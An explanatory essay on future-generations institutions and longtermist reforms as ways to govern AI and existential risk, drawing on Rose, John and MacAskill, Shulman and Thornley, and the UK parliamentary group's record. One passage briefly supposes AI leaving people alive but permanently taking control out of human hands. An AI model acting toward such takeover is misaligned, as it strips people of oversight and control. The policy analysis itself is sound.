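# Future-generations institutions as a way to govern AI and existential risk

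## What future-generations institutions are and what governing AI would ask of them

A future-generations institution is a public body whose stated task includes protecting the interests of people not yet born. Those people cannot vote or lobby, and a government that answers to present voters has little reason to spend money on them. In 1983 the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren complained that modern democracies had no special mechanism to represent them. By 1993 the first such bodies existed. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the 84 countries and territories rated as free by Freedom House, an organisation that grades political liberty. He found 25 such bodies in 17 countries, and 16 of the bodies still exist. Most deal with sustainable development. Some researchers and politicians now want these bodies, or new ones modelled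 on them, to take on a different job, guarding against extreme risks, including those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

### The main forms

Four forms come up most often, and a country can have several at once.

- A commissioner or guardian for future generations is an office-holder, usually independent of ministers, who advises, reviews or challenges government on behalf of future people. Sophie Howe, a former Welsh commissioner, describes the job in Farsight's *Representing Unborn Generations* as checking public bodies against a statute and calling them out publicly when they fall short.
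- A committee for the future is a parliamentary committee that studies long-term change rather than one department's policy. Finland's parliament set one up in 1993.
- A foresight unit is a team inside government that works out several possible futures and tests present plans against them, as the Centre for Strategic Futures does in the office of Singapore's prime minister.
- An impact-assessment duty is a rule rather than a body. Jones, O’Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, propose one for Britain: the notes that accompany every government bill would have to state its long-term risks.

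Rose's list also includes ten sustainability councils, where employers, unions, environmental groups and usually ministries sit together and issue recommendations. Nearly all 25 bodies could publicise, advise and recommend, but only four could force a response, for example by delaying a bill, going to court, or making a recommendation that the government must answer in writing.

### Why the environment came first

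The names of these bodies reflect their roots in sustainable development. Seventeen of the 25 names contain the word "sustainable", and only six mention future generations. In 1987 the Brundtland Report, a UN document on environment and development, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without leaving later generations unable to meet theirs. That definition brought unborn people into the language governments use in their work. According to United Nations University, Malta proposed a guardian to speak for future generations at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. The proposal was left out of the final document, but the first four bodies on Rose's list date from 1993.

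Later advocates also focused on the environment. *Models for Protecting the Environment for Future Generations* (2008), from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, presents ombudsmen and guardians as ways to protect the environment. The World Future Council's *High Commissioner for Future Generations* (2016) argues for a UN office by comparing irreversible environmental damage with the threat to peace after the Second World War. *The Necessity and Powers of Future Generations Organisations* (2017), by Fülöp, Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations, also starts from ecological crisis.

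Political considerations also favored a focus on the environment. Earlier drafts of the Hungarian law covered justice between generations in general, and *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026) describes how its supporters narrowed it to the environment to win the large majority they needed. Clean air and water benefit people alive today as well as their descendants, and the ombudsman's office itself wrote that the interests of the two groups largely overlap. Politicians could therefore vote for the office without pitting the interests of current voters against those of future generations.

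Jones and colleagues compared six future-generations institutions and concluded that only Israel's had a mandate to consider risks from technological development. That is slightly too strong, since they also report that Finland's committee must cover how new technology affects society. But studying those effects is very different from guarding against a catastrophe, and their conclusion seems right if it is limited to the latter.

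### Existential, catastrophic and extreme risk

The terms for very large dangers overlap. Jones and colleagues, following the *Global Challenges Report 2016*, define a global catastrophic risk as an event or process that would kill about a tenth of the world's population (some 800 million people today) or do comparable damage. An existential risk would cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. Extreme risk, the loosest term and the one UK policy writing prefers, means a high-impact threat with potentially global reach, whether or not anyone expects it to end civilisation.

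Jones and colleagues also separate ongoing risks, such as nuclear war, which could happen in any year, from emerging risks, which may be unlikely now but will become much more likely. They class AI as an emerging risk, along with synthetic biology, geoengineering and catastrophic climate change. They write that AI's effects are very uncertain but that expert estimates suggest a "non-negligible probability of catastrophic harm", though they attach no number to that phrase.

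A country that pays to reduce a global risk bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads across the world and to people who do not exist yet. Jones and colleagues therefore expect governments to underinvest, whichever party is in power. One need not accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, to see this problem with the incentives.

### The frontier in late 2026

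The chapter by Jones and colleagues derives from a 2018 article, and the word "emerging" has become dated since then. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and in November 2026 the lead changed within days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three big American developers, all released between 9 and 18 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model capability.

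AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own, succeed at research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%. These are OpenAI's figures about its own product, and success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI says humans remain central to the work.

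Outside testers report the same trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast. They also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which may be the bigger problem for a regulator.

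Few countries host the development of general AI models. *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026), a review of November's AI news by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists new general models only from American companies (OpenAI, Google) and Chinese ones (Alibaba, Zhipu, Baidu). A UN scientific panel on AI pointed out in November that other countries can use existing systems or adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most governments would therefore be trying to manage a risk that foreign companies create.

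### What governing AI involves

Governing AI requires someone outside the company to be able to examine the model. Every November flagship on TecAdmin's list is closed, which means customers can send requests over the internet and receive answers but cannot download the model. Developers also decide who may use the riskiest versions. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, only to security customers it has approved. Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly for organisations that pass its checks. A public body with no legal right of access would also need the developer's permission. Open-weight models pose the opposite problem, because anyone can inspect them but nobody can withdraw them after release.

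Access is of little use without people who know how to use it. Evaluators set a model tasks, compare the results with those of skilled humans or earlier models, and judge whether a low score reflects inability or a bad test. Even a finished piece of AI work can be too difficult to check by ordinary means. Xinhua reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and published four pages of explanation with about 17 million lines of code. A computer had formally verified the proof, but mathematicians had not yet reviewed it.

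Evaluation changes nothing if developers may ignore the results, so governing AI also requires rules that bind companies. A French expert committee advised President Macron on 10 November to tighten regulation of generative AI, including through risk assessments before a product goes on the market. OpenAI itself argues that governments should require laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Future-generations bodies usually address their recommendations to ministries and councils, and private developers can ignore them.

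Things will still go wrong, and when they do, an authority needs to hear about it quickly. On 27 November the College Board, which runs the main American university entrance test, confirmed that hackers had broken into one of its systems. Early findings suggest that they used an open-source AI tool called ARTEX. The FBI had already warned that hackers were using it against American companies and agencies. Such a warning depends on earlier victims reporting attacks.

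The last task is agreement between states, because a rule in one country can move the work to another. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by credible and independent oversight. Three days later, President Putin said that Russia must update its national strategy to win a leading position in AI. Both statements appear in a Xinhua review. Putin's aim partly explains why Guterres's proposal is hard to carry out.

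River pollution, the sort of problem the Welsh commissioner has helped ministers with, is different. An inspector can take samples above and below the factory outfall. The factory is in the country whose law applies, the damage builds up over seasons, and people living by the river complain. The Hungarian ombudsman's office suited this kind of harm well. In its first 18 months it handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations, and recipients of its recommendations had 30 days to answer. The three American developers replaced their flagship models in a third of that time. An AI catastrophe might also produce no complaints until it was too late to act on them.

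The contrast has limits, since future-generations bodies have worked for years on climate change, which is global and hard to attribute to any one polluter. Some harms from AI also resemble the river. The French committee worried about chatbots that flatter their users and about damage to people's mental health and ability to think, which a commissioner could study by ordinary means. The harms that fit these bodies badly are the sudden and very large ones.

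### Five tests

The usual criteria for assessing future-generations bodies only partly fit the task of governing AI. Jones and colleagues endorse a list from the World Future Council, which consists of independence, transparency, legitimacy, access to information, accessibility and authority. Rose scores a body's formal capacity, meaning its instruments, its access to the stages of policy-making and the branches of government, and its legal footing. Neither list covers whether the body can judge a technical subject or whether its authority extends to a company on another continent. Both questions matter a great deal for AI, and the five tests used here include them.

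- Mandate: is the subject within the body's remit? The law behind Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations named technology as well as the environment.
- Expertise: can the body judge the subject? Most of the Hungarian ombudsman's 35 staff were lawyers, who could take apart a planning decision but would have struggled to evaluate an AI model.
- Powers: what can the body compel? The Israeli commissioner could decide how long he needed to assess a bill, which in effect let him delay it.
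- Reach: does its authority extend to those who create the risk? Hungary's ombudsman could demand even confidential information from businesses, but a Hungarian statute would hardly have opened the files of a developer in California.
- Independence: can the body survive a government that dislikes its advice? In 2011 Viktor Orbán's governing coalition placed the Hungarian ombudsman under another commissioner, and he resigned the following year.

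An institution's powers and its independence are in tension. The Israeli office and the original Hungarian one had the highest formal capacity of the bodies Rose scored, and politicians dismantled both. Jones and colleagues see a dilemma here, because politicians abolish strong institutions and the ones they tolerate are too weak to do much. Rose's evidence suggests that weakness does not protect institutions either, since the four lowest-scoring bodies no longer exist. Neither pattern proves much, because there are only 25 cases and other explanations are possible (cost was also an issue in Israel). Still, a body with real authority over frontier AI would probably face a sharper dilemma than a river commissioner, since it could antagonize some very rich companies as well as ministers.

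## The longtermist proposal to redesign government for future people

Politicians dismantled the Israeli and Hungarian offices within a few years, so anyone who wants a stronger body for future generations has to explain why it would fare better. The most ambitious proposal comes from the philosophers John and MacAskill in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a 2020 working paper later published in the essay collection *The Long View*. They start from longtermism. They hold that each future person matters as much as anyone alive today, and future people will probably outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. A government that ignores future people therefore ignores most of the people its decisions affect.

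### Why governments look only a few years ahead

John and MacAskill trace short-termism to what politicians know, what they want and the institutions they work in. Nobody knows much about the distant effects of a policy, and it is rational to give an uncertain benefit less weight than a sure one. Politicians also make plain mistakes, such as repeating whatever worked last time. John and MacAskill suggest that when the coronavirus appeared, officials may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of making a forecast from its own infection and fatality rates.

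Impatience and loyalty to friends and family also lead people to favour the present over the future. Political institutions add to this bias. Elections reward visible benefits within a few years, budget estimates rarely cover more than a decade, and no government can bind its successors, so voters have good reason to doubt any promise that takes thirty years to keep. A minister who understands a distant danger and wants to act may lose her seat for doing so, and more research would not remove that risk.

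The diagnosis is plausible, but there is little evidence that new institutions would change much. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, spent about 15 days on the subject for its *Medium Investigation*. Its researchers were about 60% confident that institutional structure is a major reason why policy outcomes differ. They had not examined the causes of short-termism much beyond reading John and MacAskill, and they were unsure how much removing those causes would change policy.

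John and MacAskill propose four reforms but do not apply them to AI, so an invented case may help. Suppose a country requires developers to obtain a licence before they release a frontier model. A company applies to release a model that can break into computer systems by itself and, according to tests, could give a novice useful help in making a pathogen. The company promises new medicines and expects large profits. A foreign rival is a few weeks behind, and the regulator has 60 days to decide.

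### Research institutions and archivists

The mildest reform is a set of permanent research institutions inside government. They would track long-term trends, summarise existing research for legislators, estimate the effects of policies and point out problems that fall outside the electoral cycle. John and MacAskill want the institutions to set their own agenda, and suggest that professional associations rather than ministers could choose the researchers. The institutions could not block decisions, though the legislature might have to read their reports and reply. John and MacAskill also mention archivists but barely explain their role. In John's later paper, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, archivists help future citizens find the information they need to judge past decisions.

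The main precedent is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995 and produced 750 studies. Congress abolished it even though 91% of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or better in 1990, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion.

Such an institution could do its best work on the AI licence before the company applied. It could publish methods for estimating how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, and build a staff that the regulator could consult. Once the 60 days began, it would need the company's permission to inspect the model, because John and MacAskill give it no right to inspect a private product. It would also report to the legislature, although the regulator makes the decision. And since its remit would cover everything of long-term importance, from soil to pensions, it might employ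 only a handful of people who could evaluate a frontier model.

### Posterity impact assessments

John and MacAskill propose requiring a posterity impact assessment for every proposed law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. They model it on the environmental impact assessment, which requires whoever proposes a project to study the damage it could do, commit to a plan for reducing that damage and accept legal liability if the study is wrong or the plan isn't followed. The legislators behind a bill would have to research its long-run effects and publish their findings so that opponents could criticize them. They could not give an effect less weight just because it was centuries away.

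Enforcement could be soft, relying on embarrassment, or hard, requiring legislators who propose a risky bill to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. Expected benefits could offset the cost.

The duty John and MacAskill describe applies to bills, so it would not cover a decision to license an AI model. It would apply earlier, to the bill that created the licensing system, and might force that bill's sponsors to say how much risk a licensed model may carry. A government could easily extend the duty to licences, and could then charge the company the premium.

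The premium is hard to set because it depends on how likely assessors think a disaster is. If they estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model causes $10 trillion of damage, a fair premium is $10 billion, and the company may well withdraw. If they estimate a 1-in-100,000 chance, the premium is $100 million, which a leading developer could easily pay. Insurers usually settle such disagreements by looking at past losses, but here there are none. Insurance doesn't work at all for human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

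### Futures assemblies

A futures assembly is a permanent citizens' assembly with an explicit mandate to represent future generations. A lottery would pick 50 to 250 citizens to serve for about two years. That is long enough to learn the job, and John and MacAskill hope it is too short for lobbyists to win them over. Members would earn roughly what national legislators earn, set their own agenda and call in experts. The government could ignore their advice, but doing so would do some damage to its reputation, because the members would be a fair sample of the public.

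No country has tried this, but many have used temporary citizens' assemblies. Ireland's, with 100 members, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. John's later paper reports that 98% of members of the British assembly on climate change said they had understood almost everything the others in their group said, and 94% felt respected when people disagreed with them. These are good signs about the quality of the conversation, but they don't show whether the members gave good advice about the distant future, which nobody can check yet.

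Abortion is also an unusually good subject for an assembly chosen by lottery, because the dispute is largely about values. Assessing an AI model requires technical knowledge too, so an assembly would need experts to explain what the model can do, and the applicant probably employs some of the best ones. Still, testing cannot settle how much danger a society should accept in return for new medicines. An assembly that had spent a year on that question could give a nervous regulator the political cover to refuse an application, but it could not do this from scratch in 60 days. In John's later design, members spend about their first year learning and judging the work of a previous assembly, and developers could release several new models in that time.

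### A legislative house for future generations

John and MacAskill chose these three reforms partly because they all rely on persuasion. They conclude from Israel and Hungary that a body with a veto is too partisan to survive a change of government. They hope that weaker institutions will make stronger ones possible later, though the weakest bodies on Rose's list did not last either. Over the coming decades and centuries, they want reformers to consider a much stronger institution, an upper house of the legislature responsible only for future generations.

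The lower house would look after people alive today. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to approve it, and a constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people against either house. A lottery among eligible voters would fill the upper house, with some seats reserved for randomly chosen experts from different fields. Its members would set long-term performance targets with an independent research institution, and would have to cite those targets whenever they publicly justified a decision. John's later paper lists a level of existential risk, as estimated by prediction markets, as one target a future-oriented assembly might adopt.

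Under John and MacAskill's "backwards pensioning", members of the upper house would receive pensions that depended on how their decisions had turned out decades later. A later upper house might set the amount, knowing that its successors would set its own members' pensions in the same way. Members would have to be fairly young when they took office, or most would die before their pensions could be set.

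This house could block a new law but not our licence, which the regulator grants under a law already in force. The value of the veto therefore depends on the existing law. If that law forbids the release of any frontier model without a licence, the upper house could provide real protection by stopping a later government from repealing it. If the country has no AI law, the veto is useless because the company needs nobody's permission. The upper house could write its own AI bill, but the lower house could reject it. A veto preserves whatever the law already allows, which is usually nearly everything when a technology is new. None of the four reforms could stop the foreign rival from releasing its model abroad.

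John and MacAskill admit that the upper house is speculative and would need a more future-minded culture than any modern nation has.

### Who would the new bodies serve?

In July 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticised John and MacAskill's paper using public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes people in politics pursue their own interests as they do in markets. Unlike a politician, who can lose her seat for neglecting her voters, an assembly member loses nothing by neglecting people not yet born. Riedel asked what would make members serve future citizens, and whether the proposal relied on the mandate alone, with no enforcement or feedback.

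He had similar doubts about the other reforms. Interest groups with short-term aims would try to capture the research institutions. People who disliked a project for ordinary reasons would use posterity assessments to delay it, as they already do with environmental ones. Posterity assessments would also be harder to check, because environmental forecasts often prove right or wrong within a reasonable time. In the licensing case, the applicant's domestic competitors would have an obvious motive to claim concern for posterity and ask for another six months of study.

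In his reply, John conceded that the futures assembly has no strong mechanism for making its members care more about future people. He said it relies on the concern that nearly everyone already feels, and frees members from the elections, donors and party fights that keep politicians from acting on it. To prevent capture, he suggested choosing researchers by lot or through professional associations and changing the leadership often. He found the point about assessments the hardest to answer. He suggested that an independent research institution, rather than politicians, could write them, but he remained unsure how to keep them from being used for obstruction.

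This reply seems right, but removing a bad incentive doesn't create a good one. Even the best evidence that a mandate alone can work is weak. In a Japanese study that John cites, parents who cast an extra vote on behalf of their children chose a different party from their usual one in a sizable minority of cases, but it is much easier to motivate people to act for their own children than for strangers in the year 2300.

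John's later paper tries to supply the missing incentive by developing the pension idea. Members of a futures assembly would receive a bonus about 30 years after they served, and a later assembly would set its size. For example, the assembly of 2060 would judge the assembly of 2030, and the assembly of 2090 would judge that of 2060, partly on how well it had judged its predecessor. The members in 2030 would then have a reason to please people who want to please the people of 2090. John hopes to extend the chain much further.

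The chain can break in two ways. If everyone knows which assembly will be the last, that assembly has no financial reason to judge honestly. The assembly before it can foresee this and stops trying, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier assembly, back to the present. John thinks the scheme could survive if everybody trusted the last assembly to be fair out of a sense of justice, as juries usually are. If the chain has no known end, the economist Charlotte Siegmann proves in an appendix that, under certain conditions, it is rational for each assembly to choose the policies it expects the next one to reward. But those policies can be bad as well as good, and a series of assemblies that pay one another full bonuses regardless of performance is also stable. John expects the official mandate to steer members towards judging honestly, and the public to abolish a plainly corrupt assembly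 along with its bonuses. He acknowledges that without small-scale experiments it is hard to know how well any of this would work.

The bonus is also a weaker incentive when the risks are extreme, because it motivates people only if they expect to be alive, and the institution to exist, when the money is due. The more dangerous they believe AI to be, the less the bonus motivates them.

Judging by results also rewards reckless gambles. Suppose the 2030 assembly supports a licence with a 10% chance of ending in disaster. Nine times out of ten, the judges of 2060 will see new medicines and no disaster, and will pay the assembly's members. If the disaster happens, there may be no judges left to penalise them. Had the assembly opposed the licence, the judges would see only the loss of the medicines. John considers judging members instead by what they could have known at the time, and finds neither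 method clearly better. For a risk of extinction, only the second method makes sense, and it requires later judges to reconstruct what experts believed about a long-obsolete model.

Market incentives to protect future people are hard to design. In 2019 John published *Institutions for Future Generations*, a list of 33 possible designs, and a reader suggested adding another. Every citizen would receive a security that paid out in 2119, based on how people that year rated the previous century's decisions. Other readers soon pointed out two flaws. An owner could sell the security just before doing something harmful, and the owners in 2119 would rate their ancestors highly to raise the payout.

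Even sincere members of a futures assembly could do harm. John and MacAskill see relying on what worked in the recent past as a source of short-termism. The critique *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform* responds that long-range fears inspired harsh population-control programmes in India and China, and that relying on the recent past would have prevented the suffering they caused. An assembly that overestimated the danger from AI could also force living people to make large sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway.

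### The case that leaves future people out

The proposal has interested donors as a way to reduce existential risk. Founders Pledge followed its investigation with a full report, *Longtermist institutional reform* (Goth and Lerner, 2022). In its summary, the charity gives the example of a plague that ends civilisation and so deprives trillions of future people of happy lives. That may be true, but the plague would also kill people alive now, who can vote, unlike future people.

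Shulman and Thornley base a rival argument on that observation in their 2024 working paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. They argue that governments should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter at all. They rely on cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth the money.

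Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the tenth of the population that Jones and colleagues use. They take their estimates for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe. Spread evenly over the century, that comes to 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

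They then add up the ten-year cost of a package of precautions. Most of the money goes to defenses against biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion. The total is $319.6 billion, but they assume $400 billion to be safe.

To compare this with lives, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, which agencies derive from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley multiply the cut in risk by 5/9, by the US population and by this value, then discount the result as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade. The table shows their cautious version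 and the one they find more reasonable.

| | Cautious | More reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| US population | 330 million | 330 million |
| American lives saved, on average | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit in today's money | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
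| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | about $20 |

About 80% of the life-years saved in the United States would go to Americans who are already alive. On the cautious estimate, their share of the benefit is $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even without counting people not yet born.

The most doubtful input is the estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and to accept that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand, or 0.1 percent. No trial has tested this judgement. On the cautious figures, the package would break even if it cut risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. The pandemic measures have a stronger defence, because they could pay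 for themselves by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

The estimates of danger are most speculative for AI, as Shulman and Thornley themselves say, and the ones they cite date from 2020 to 2022. But the sum at stake is small. With their cautious inputs, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000, so the spending could be worthwhile even if Ord's 10% estimate is far too high.

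Shulman and Thornley also think governments should not try to act on the strongest longtermist reasoning. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. They don't think this approach would add much safety, because ordinary analysis would already fund the best measures, and each additional measure would reduce the risk by less. In their example, engineered pathogens pose a 1% risk. Safer research or an early-warning network would halve it on its own, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

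Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people alive today. If citizens want to pay for them out of moral concern, Shulman and Thornley say, the government should count that as a benefit. This is the one way they let concern for future people affect spending. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify $1.65 billion of annual spending. Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more, but say they should commit themselves not to push the government beyond what the public is willing to pay.

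### Is AI risk about representing future people?

Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, distinguish targeted reforms from broad ones, and urgent reforms from patient ones. John and MacAskill's programme is mostly broad, and its boldest part is very patient. A decision on a dangerous AI model, by contrast, is targeted and urgent. If the danger would arise within a few years, a representative of future people might not add anything.

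There is a strong case that preventing a near-term AI catastrophe does not require an institution for future generations, because the victims would be people alive now. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is larger when the danger is nearer. Discounting over three years instead of ten raises the cautious estimate from $646 billion to about $1.04 trillion. Shulman and Thornley describe other reasons why governments neglect such dangers. People struggle to imagine a global catastrophe, campaigners spend their own time and money while everyone shares the benefit, and politicians win few votes for a disaster that does not happen. A regulator with skilled staff and legal access to the models would address most of these problems more directly than a guardian of the unborn. Such a guardian might even do harm by making protection for today's voters look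 like a favour to their descendants.

A future-generations institution could be a lasting advocate for cost-benefit analysis, but so could an office for extreme risks, which wouldn't need to claim to speak for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists will volunteer as advocates, but a permanent public office would have more standing. *Should we prioritize long term existential risk* adds that most efforts to reduce such risks, like arms treaties, probably wear off over a few decades, which favours institutions that last.

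A better argument for a representative concerns gambles that living people would want to take. Suppose the model in our licensing case has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. For the United States, that is an expected loss of 33,000 lives, or $389 billion if each life is valued at $11.8 million. If the medicines and profits are worth $400 billion to Americans, the benefits exceed the expected loss, which favours granting the licence. A 70-year-old with cancer might reasonably agree. People born later would share some of the benefits, but if the gamble failed, none of them would ever exist, and the calculation leaves out that loss. A similar problem arises if AI left everyone alive and comfortable but permanently took control out of human hands. Living people might accept that bargain, and it would not count as a catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's terms because nobody would have died.

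They could reply that citizens' moral concern belongs in the sum, and that people do care about extinction. In a survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were also asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life now. People can also care about posterity without being longtermists, since in many moral traditions it would be terrible for one generation to end human history. But the survey suggests that people's answers depend heavily on whether someone has reminded them of the future, and a company applying for a licence is unlikely to do so.

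Shulman and Thornley are therefore more persuasive on spending, and AI safety research can be justified without a representative of future people. A representative could change the outcome in a narrower set of cases, where a dangerous system is attractive enough that people alive today would accept the risk. The representative would need a right to be heard before the regulator licenses the system, and none of John and MacAskill's four reforms provides that right.

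## The UK parliamentary group and the bill for future generations

John and MacAskill proposed reforms for democracies in general, and the boldest might take a century. A few Cambridge students had already begun a smaller effort in Britain. After researching how other countries represent future generations, they set up a group of MPs and peers in October 2017 to press the issue in Parliament. Jones and colleagues published their paper on the subject in February 2018. The parliamentary group then backed a bill to create a national commission for future generations. The bill passed the House of Lords in 2022 but never became law.

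### From technological risk to an office for the future

Jones and colleagues assume that society cares about future generations, and argue that economic growth and new technology have made the present generation far more dangerous to its descendants than earlier generations were to us. Scholars had studied how to represent future people in decisions about climate change and species loss, but as far as Jones and colleagues could tell, nobody had done the same for technological catastrophes. They therefore examined six existing institutions for anything the UK could use.

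Finland's committee has little formal power, but the government has tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the future, and the committee has outlasted the other five. Jones and colleagues credit its support from all parties and its 17 members' position as working parliamentarians, who can raise concerns informally with other members of parliament. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures teaches civil servants to look for early signs of unlikely but very damaging events, which is close to what catastrophic risk requires. But one party has governed Singapore for more than half a century, so its ministers can plan ahead without much fear of losing office. Scotland's Futures Forum held over 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but it is hard to tell whether they changed any policy.

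Britain's own failed precedent was the Sustainable Development Commission, which reviewed the plans of government departments and often disagreed with them. It had no statutory basis, and the government abolished it in 2010. A statute would have given it only limited protection, because the UK has no higher constitutional law and Parliament can repeal any Act.

Jones and colleagues concluded that a British institution should begin without substantive powers and build support across the parties. They recommended starting with a parliamentary group and, in the longer term, creating a joint committee of both Houses to check every government bill, as an existing committee does for human rights. They also recommended that research institutes, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), form a panel to advise the government, and that any new institution have an explicit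 mandate to consider existential risks from technology. They rejected the philosopher Rupert Read's proposal for a third house of Parliament, chosen by lot and with a veto. Read's proposal resembles the upper house that John and MacAskill later described.

Six cases is a small sample, and the criteria Jones and colleagues used to judge success probably favoured mild institutions. The criteria were influence on decisions, public debate and longevity. They admit that influence is hard to define. Longevity is easy to measure, but an institution may last a long time because it provokes little opposition. They accept that their proposals may be too weak, but preferred a small step to none.

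### What the parliamentary group could do

An all-party parliamentary group, or APPG, consists of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest. It must register with Parliament and elect officers every year, but is otherwise informal. It can hold meetings, publish reports and invite ministers to speak. Unlike a select committee, it cannot summon witnesses or require the government to reply to its findings. Outside organisations often do the work of running an APPG, and Jones and colleagues describe such groups as a way for charities, campaigners and businesses to lobby.

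Two students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk agreed to provide its secretariat. The group launched in January 2018 with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and 17 other members, including the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the centre. The centre said at the time that the group would focus on extreme technological risks.

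Sam Hilton, a former civil servant with a background in effective altruism, began running the group with Caroline Baylon in late 2018. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many longtermists belong to it. They started with about £30,000. By June 2022, the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of CSER.

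That is a modest sum for several years' work, and Hilton thinks it bought a lot. In *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton, 2021), he writes that about one year of full-time staff work helped to create Lord Bird's bill and pushed Parliament to set up a select committee on risk assessment. He was less confident in the *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (2020), where he wrote that the committee's approval, which came just as he finished writing, took the group from "having almost no impact" to "having some impact".

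Five years later he reviewed the group's impact in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (Hilton, 2025). He gives each policy change an impact rating and two percentages. The first, attribution, is the group's share of all the useful work that outsiders did to bring the change about. The second, the counterfactual figure, is the chance that the change would not have happened without the group.

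| Claimed achievement | Impact | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee on risk, and a government promise in 2021 to review its risk assessment | Medium, previously high | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish plans for a future generations commissioner | Low, previously medium | 45%, previously 95% | 95% |

Hilton believes the government now assesses risks noticeably better, partly because other organisations kept pressing it to. One was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks that he co-authored. He found much less progress in Scotland, where respondents to an official consultation in 2023 disagreed about whether the country needed a commissioner.

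Hilton's percentages are one insider's guesses, although he deserves credit for marking down his own results, which campaigners seldom do. His estimate that the Lords committee had a 67% chance of not existing without the group depends on knowing what peers would have done in 2020 if nobody had lobbied them. They might well have wanted an inquiry into risk anyway, since a pandemic had just put the country into lockdown. The official response to the committee's report and the later changes to risk assessment are better evidence, although they don't show who caused them.

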